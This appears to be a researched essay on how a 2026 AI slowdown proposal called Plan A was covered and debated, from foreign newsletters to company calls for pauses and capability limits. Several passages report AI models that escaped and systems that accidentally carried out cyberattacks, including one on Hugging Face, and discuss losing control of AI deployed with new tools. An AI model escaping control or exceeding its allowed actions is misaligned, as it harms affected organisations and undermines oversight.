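The Russian business daily Kommersant reportedly ran an editorial in August 2026 that called Plan A one of the summer's most discussed topics. Searches in Russian and English found no such editorial, so the claim is poor evidence of the plan's reach. Two Kommersant articles from that month discuss AI, but neither is about Plan A. *Communism on Open-Source Code* (2026) relays a report in The Economist about Chinese interest in a planned economy run by officials and AI. *The World Should Beware of Chinese Superiority in AI* (2026), published six days later, describes the United States and China building rival coalitions while Europe looks for a balance between them.

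### Coverage in other countries

Most of the foreign coverage that turns up comes from newsletters and small websites. Budoucnost s AI, a Czech newsletter whose name means "The Future with AI", wrote about Plan A the week after the launch. Its article explains the timetable better than Axios or Semafor did, because it describes both halts and the years of controlled progress between them. But it doesn't explain how the countries would enforce their agreement, because it leaves out the search for chips, the publication of research and mutually assured compute destruction.

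The newsletter's author is glad that such knowledgeable people have written a positive plan, but prefers Plan S. The author compares Plan A to balancing on the edge of a cliff, since it deliberately brings AI close to the level of human geniuses and then tries to stop there. A training run between 2030 and 2035 could raise an AI's abilities further than anyone expected, which the author says already happens routinely. People might also be able to control an AI in its usual setting but lose control when someone deploys it with different tools. Both risks are good reasons to stop well below the level of human geniuses, but weaker reasons to stop at once, because a plan with a lower limit on AI abilities would also reduce them.

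The author also asks what people should want a superintelligence to do. Great philosophers once defended slavery, and an AI that carried out today's wishes might perpetuate today's mistakes forever. The author thinks it is naive to expect people to work out what is good in a few years, even with help from very clever AIs. Technical progress on alignment wouldn't settle this, because it concerns how to give an AI a goal, not which goal to choose.

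In October, the Russian-language site Eclibra published *90 Pages Against One Remark* (2026), which claims that a single objection from an economist, the compute overhang, breaks the plan. Its figures match Tom Davidson's, but Eclibra draws a harsher conclusion from them than he does. It also describes the plan as a freeze from 2029 to 2040, which leaves out the progress the plan allows in the early 2030s.

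Much of the foreign coverage relayed a discussion already under way in English. Budoucnost s AI opens with a line from Mowshowitz, and RT en Español reported what Vitalik Buterin had posted. Hamamoto's column for TIMEWELL was an exception, drawing on the scenario itself. Searches turned up no article about the plan in a major European, Chinese or Indian newspaper, though they may have missed some.

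### Was it one of the summer's most discussed topics?

Only a few established outlets seem to have covered Plan A that summer. Axios previewed it, Semafor ran a column, Lawfare released a podcast, and RT en Español reported on Buterin's reaction. By 11 November, four months after publication, the AI Futures Project's Substack announcement had 200 likes, 53 comments and 41 reposts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members are interested in AI risk, the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* had a score of just 11.

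These figures don't measure how many people read the scenario, which has its own website, and they leave out X and LessWrong, where much of the argument took place. They also count actions rather than people, so someone who writes several comments is counted several times. Even so, the figures are small for a topic supposedly among the most discussed of the summer.

*AI 2027* reached a wider public. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about it for The New York Times the month after its release, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The Ukrainian news site T4 summarised its two endings, and people discussed it on Chinese news sites, forums and video platforms. The Irish Examiner reported a change to its dates in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The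 AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that a postponement had annoyed Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser.

The comparison is a little unfair because *AI 2027* has had 15 more months to find readers. But Plan A came from a group that was already famous, and the New York Times interview appeared only weeks after *AI 2027* was published. There is no sign that Vance has read Plan A. Its clearest possible link to Washington so far is Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in September.

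Replies on X are no help in judging what the public thought of the plan. X tends to show a post to people with related interests, and those with strong feelings are more likely to reply. Suppose 10,000 people see a post about Plan A, and 2,000 of them oppose the plan while the rest support it. If 10% of opponents and 2% of supporters reply, the post gets 200 hostile replies and 160 friendly ones. Opponents would then write about 56% of the replies, despite being only 20% of the people who saw the post.

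Reading more replies wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from who chooses to reply. A small sample adds a second error, since the share of hostile replies in a random 50 could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. Mowshowitz picked the reactions in his round-up himself, not at random. The round-up is a good guide to the arguments people made, but not to how many people held each view.

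### The summer's other AI news

Plan A had a lot of competition for attention. On 4 June, five weeks before its launch, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. The report called on the leading AI companies to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

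In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the open letter that encouraged Kokotajlo. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *AI's Creators Are No Longer Sure They Can Stop It* (2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed in a personal capacity. The signatories asked the US government to create ways of slowing AI if progress suddenly outran society's ability to understand it, but they didn't call for an immediate halt. The Russian newspaper describes the proposal as a way to "buy time", which is also Plan A's first principle, but the phrase is too common to be evidence that the plan inspired the letter.

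News of escaped AI models soon followed. In *America's AI Dilemma*, a comment for the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Lindner (2026) describes an uncomfortable few weeks for OpenAI and Anthropic. First the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that could compete with theirs, and then both American companies had to admit that their systems had accidentally carried out cyberattacks. On a more flattering note, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 1, 2026* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten mathematical problems, each open for more than a decade.

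The cyberattacks probably did more than the scenario to bring the case for slowing AI to general readers. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, a column reprinted as far away as Moldova, former International Monetary Fund chief economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) treats the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to Washington and Beijing. He argues that winning the AI race will mean little if it creates threats that no country can handle alone.

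MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), a digest of AI news, describes a similar argument by the journalist Garrison Lovely in TIME. Lovely wanted the United States to ban training runs larger than those that had produced the escaped models, seek a verified agreement with China, and make companies disclose the models they use internally. The last two proposals resemble parts of Plan A, but Lovely based the case on the incidents. The digest also reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

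American politicians were also hearing from voters about data centres. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) covers an Axios survey of nearly 20 possible presidential candidates for 2028 and calls for a moratorium on new sites. It also reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign organisation had privately warned AI companies that anger over data centres threatened a seat in Ohio. Plan A depends on building far more data centres, so a president who won votes by promising to slow AI could lose them by carrying out the plan.

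### The debate from September to December

In September, the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown. Kommersant's *Foreign Media* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that Sam Altman of OpenAI was considering easing off in the race and hoped others would do the same. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps for slowing advanced AI, according to RYT9's *AI Gets Smart, Humans May Go Extinct!?* (2026), a Thai report. Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. BFM.ru's *How Possible Is a Universal Slowdown in AI Development?* (2026) remarked that the three men had more or less started the race themselves.

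Levi (2026) explains in *Companies Are Chasing Self-Improving AI Faster Than They Are Developing Control* that Amodei's reason was that safety work was not keeping up with progress. Anthropic promised to let independent specialists check its systems continually from inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI was willing to accept outside evaluators. This was a step towards the embedded reviewers Ajeya Cotra favours, but much less than the proposals in Plan A, since the companies would keep their research secret from the public and from one another.

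Kommersant's *AI Promptly Dropped Out* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, arguing that the United States would lose the technological race to China. Beijing was also hostile and saw the American companies' appeal as an attempt at unfair competition. BFM.ru describes the Chinese view more bluntly, as a belief that the United States wanted to hold back China's AI.

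Each government therefore had a reason to distrust a slowdown that involved the other. Verification could help with Trump's worry, because inspectors could show whether China was slowing down too. It would help less with Beijing's worry about who would gain from the terms, since Plan A's quotas favour the United States. But both governments were reacting to an appeal by American companies, so their reactions are weak evidence of how China would answer a formal offer from an American president that included inspections in both countries.

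Bavyrin, a columnist for the Russian news site Vzglyad, wrote on 17 September that the two governments were due to discuss shared risks from AI in New York at the end of that week (*The AI Threat Has Exceeded Humanity's Expectations*, 2026). He partly agreed with Washington's resistance to limits because he thought the point of no return had passed.

Kommersant summarised an October Axios report that the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were working out how the public and governments might react to an AI catastrophe. One possibility was a cyberattack that cut off the internet, banking or even power and water. The companies expected public anger at themselves and at Trump, who still didn't want to regulate the industry. Alexander wants a plan to be ready for such a crisis, but politicians might equally choose something quicker and cruder, such as a government takeover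 of the companies.

There is no good evidence that Plan A caused any of the September appeals. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, and the July cyberattacks gave both companies reasons of their own. The plan may have influenced some of the people involved, but similar proposals made a few weeks apart don't show that it did.

OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but the agreement would be between companies, not governments.

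Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That position is stricter than Plan A, which ends with a handover to AIs.

The two companies soon disagreed about how to measure a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Regulators under Plan A would face the same difficulty, because a ceiling on capability only works if they can tell when a model has reached it.
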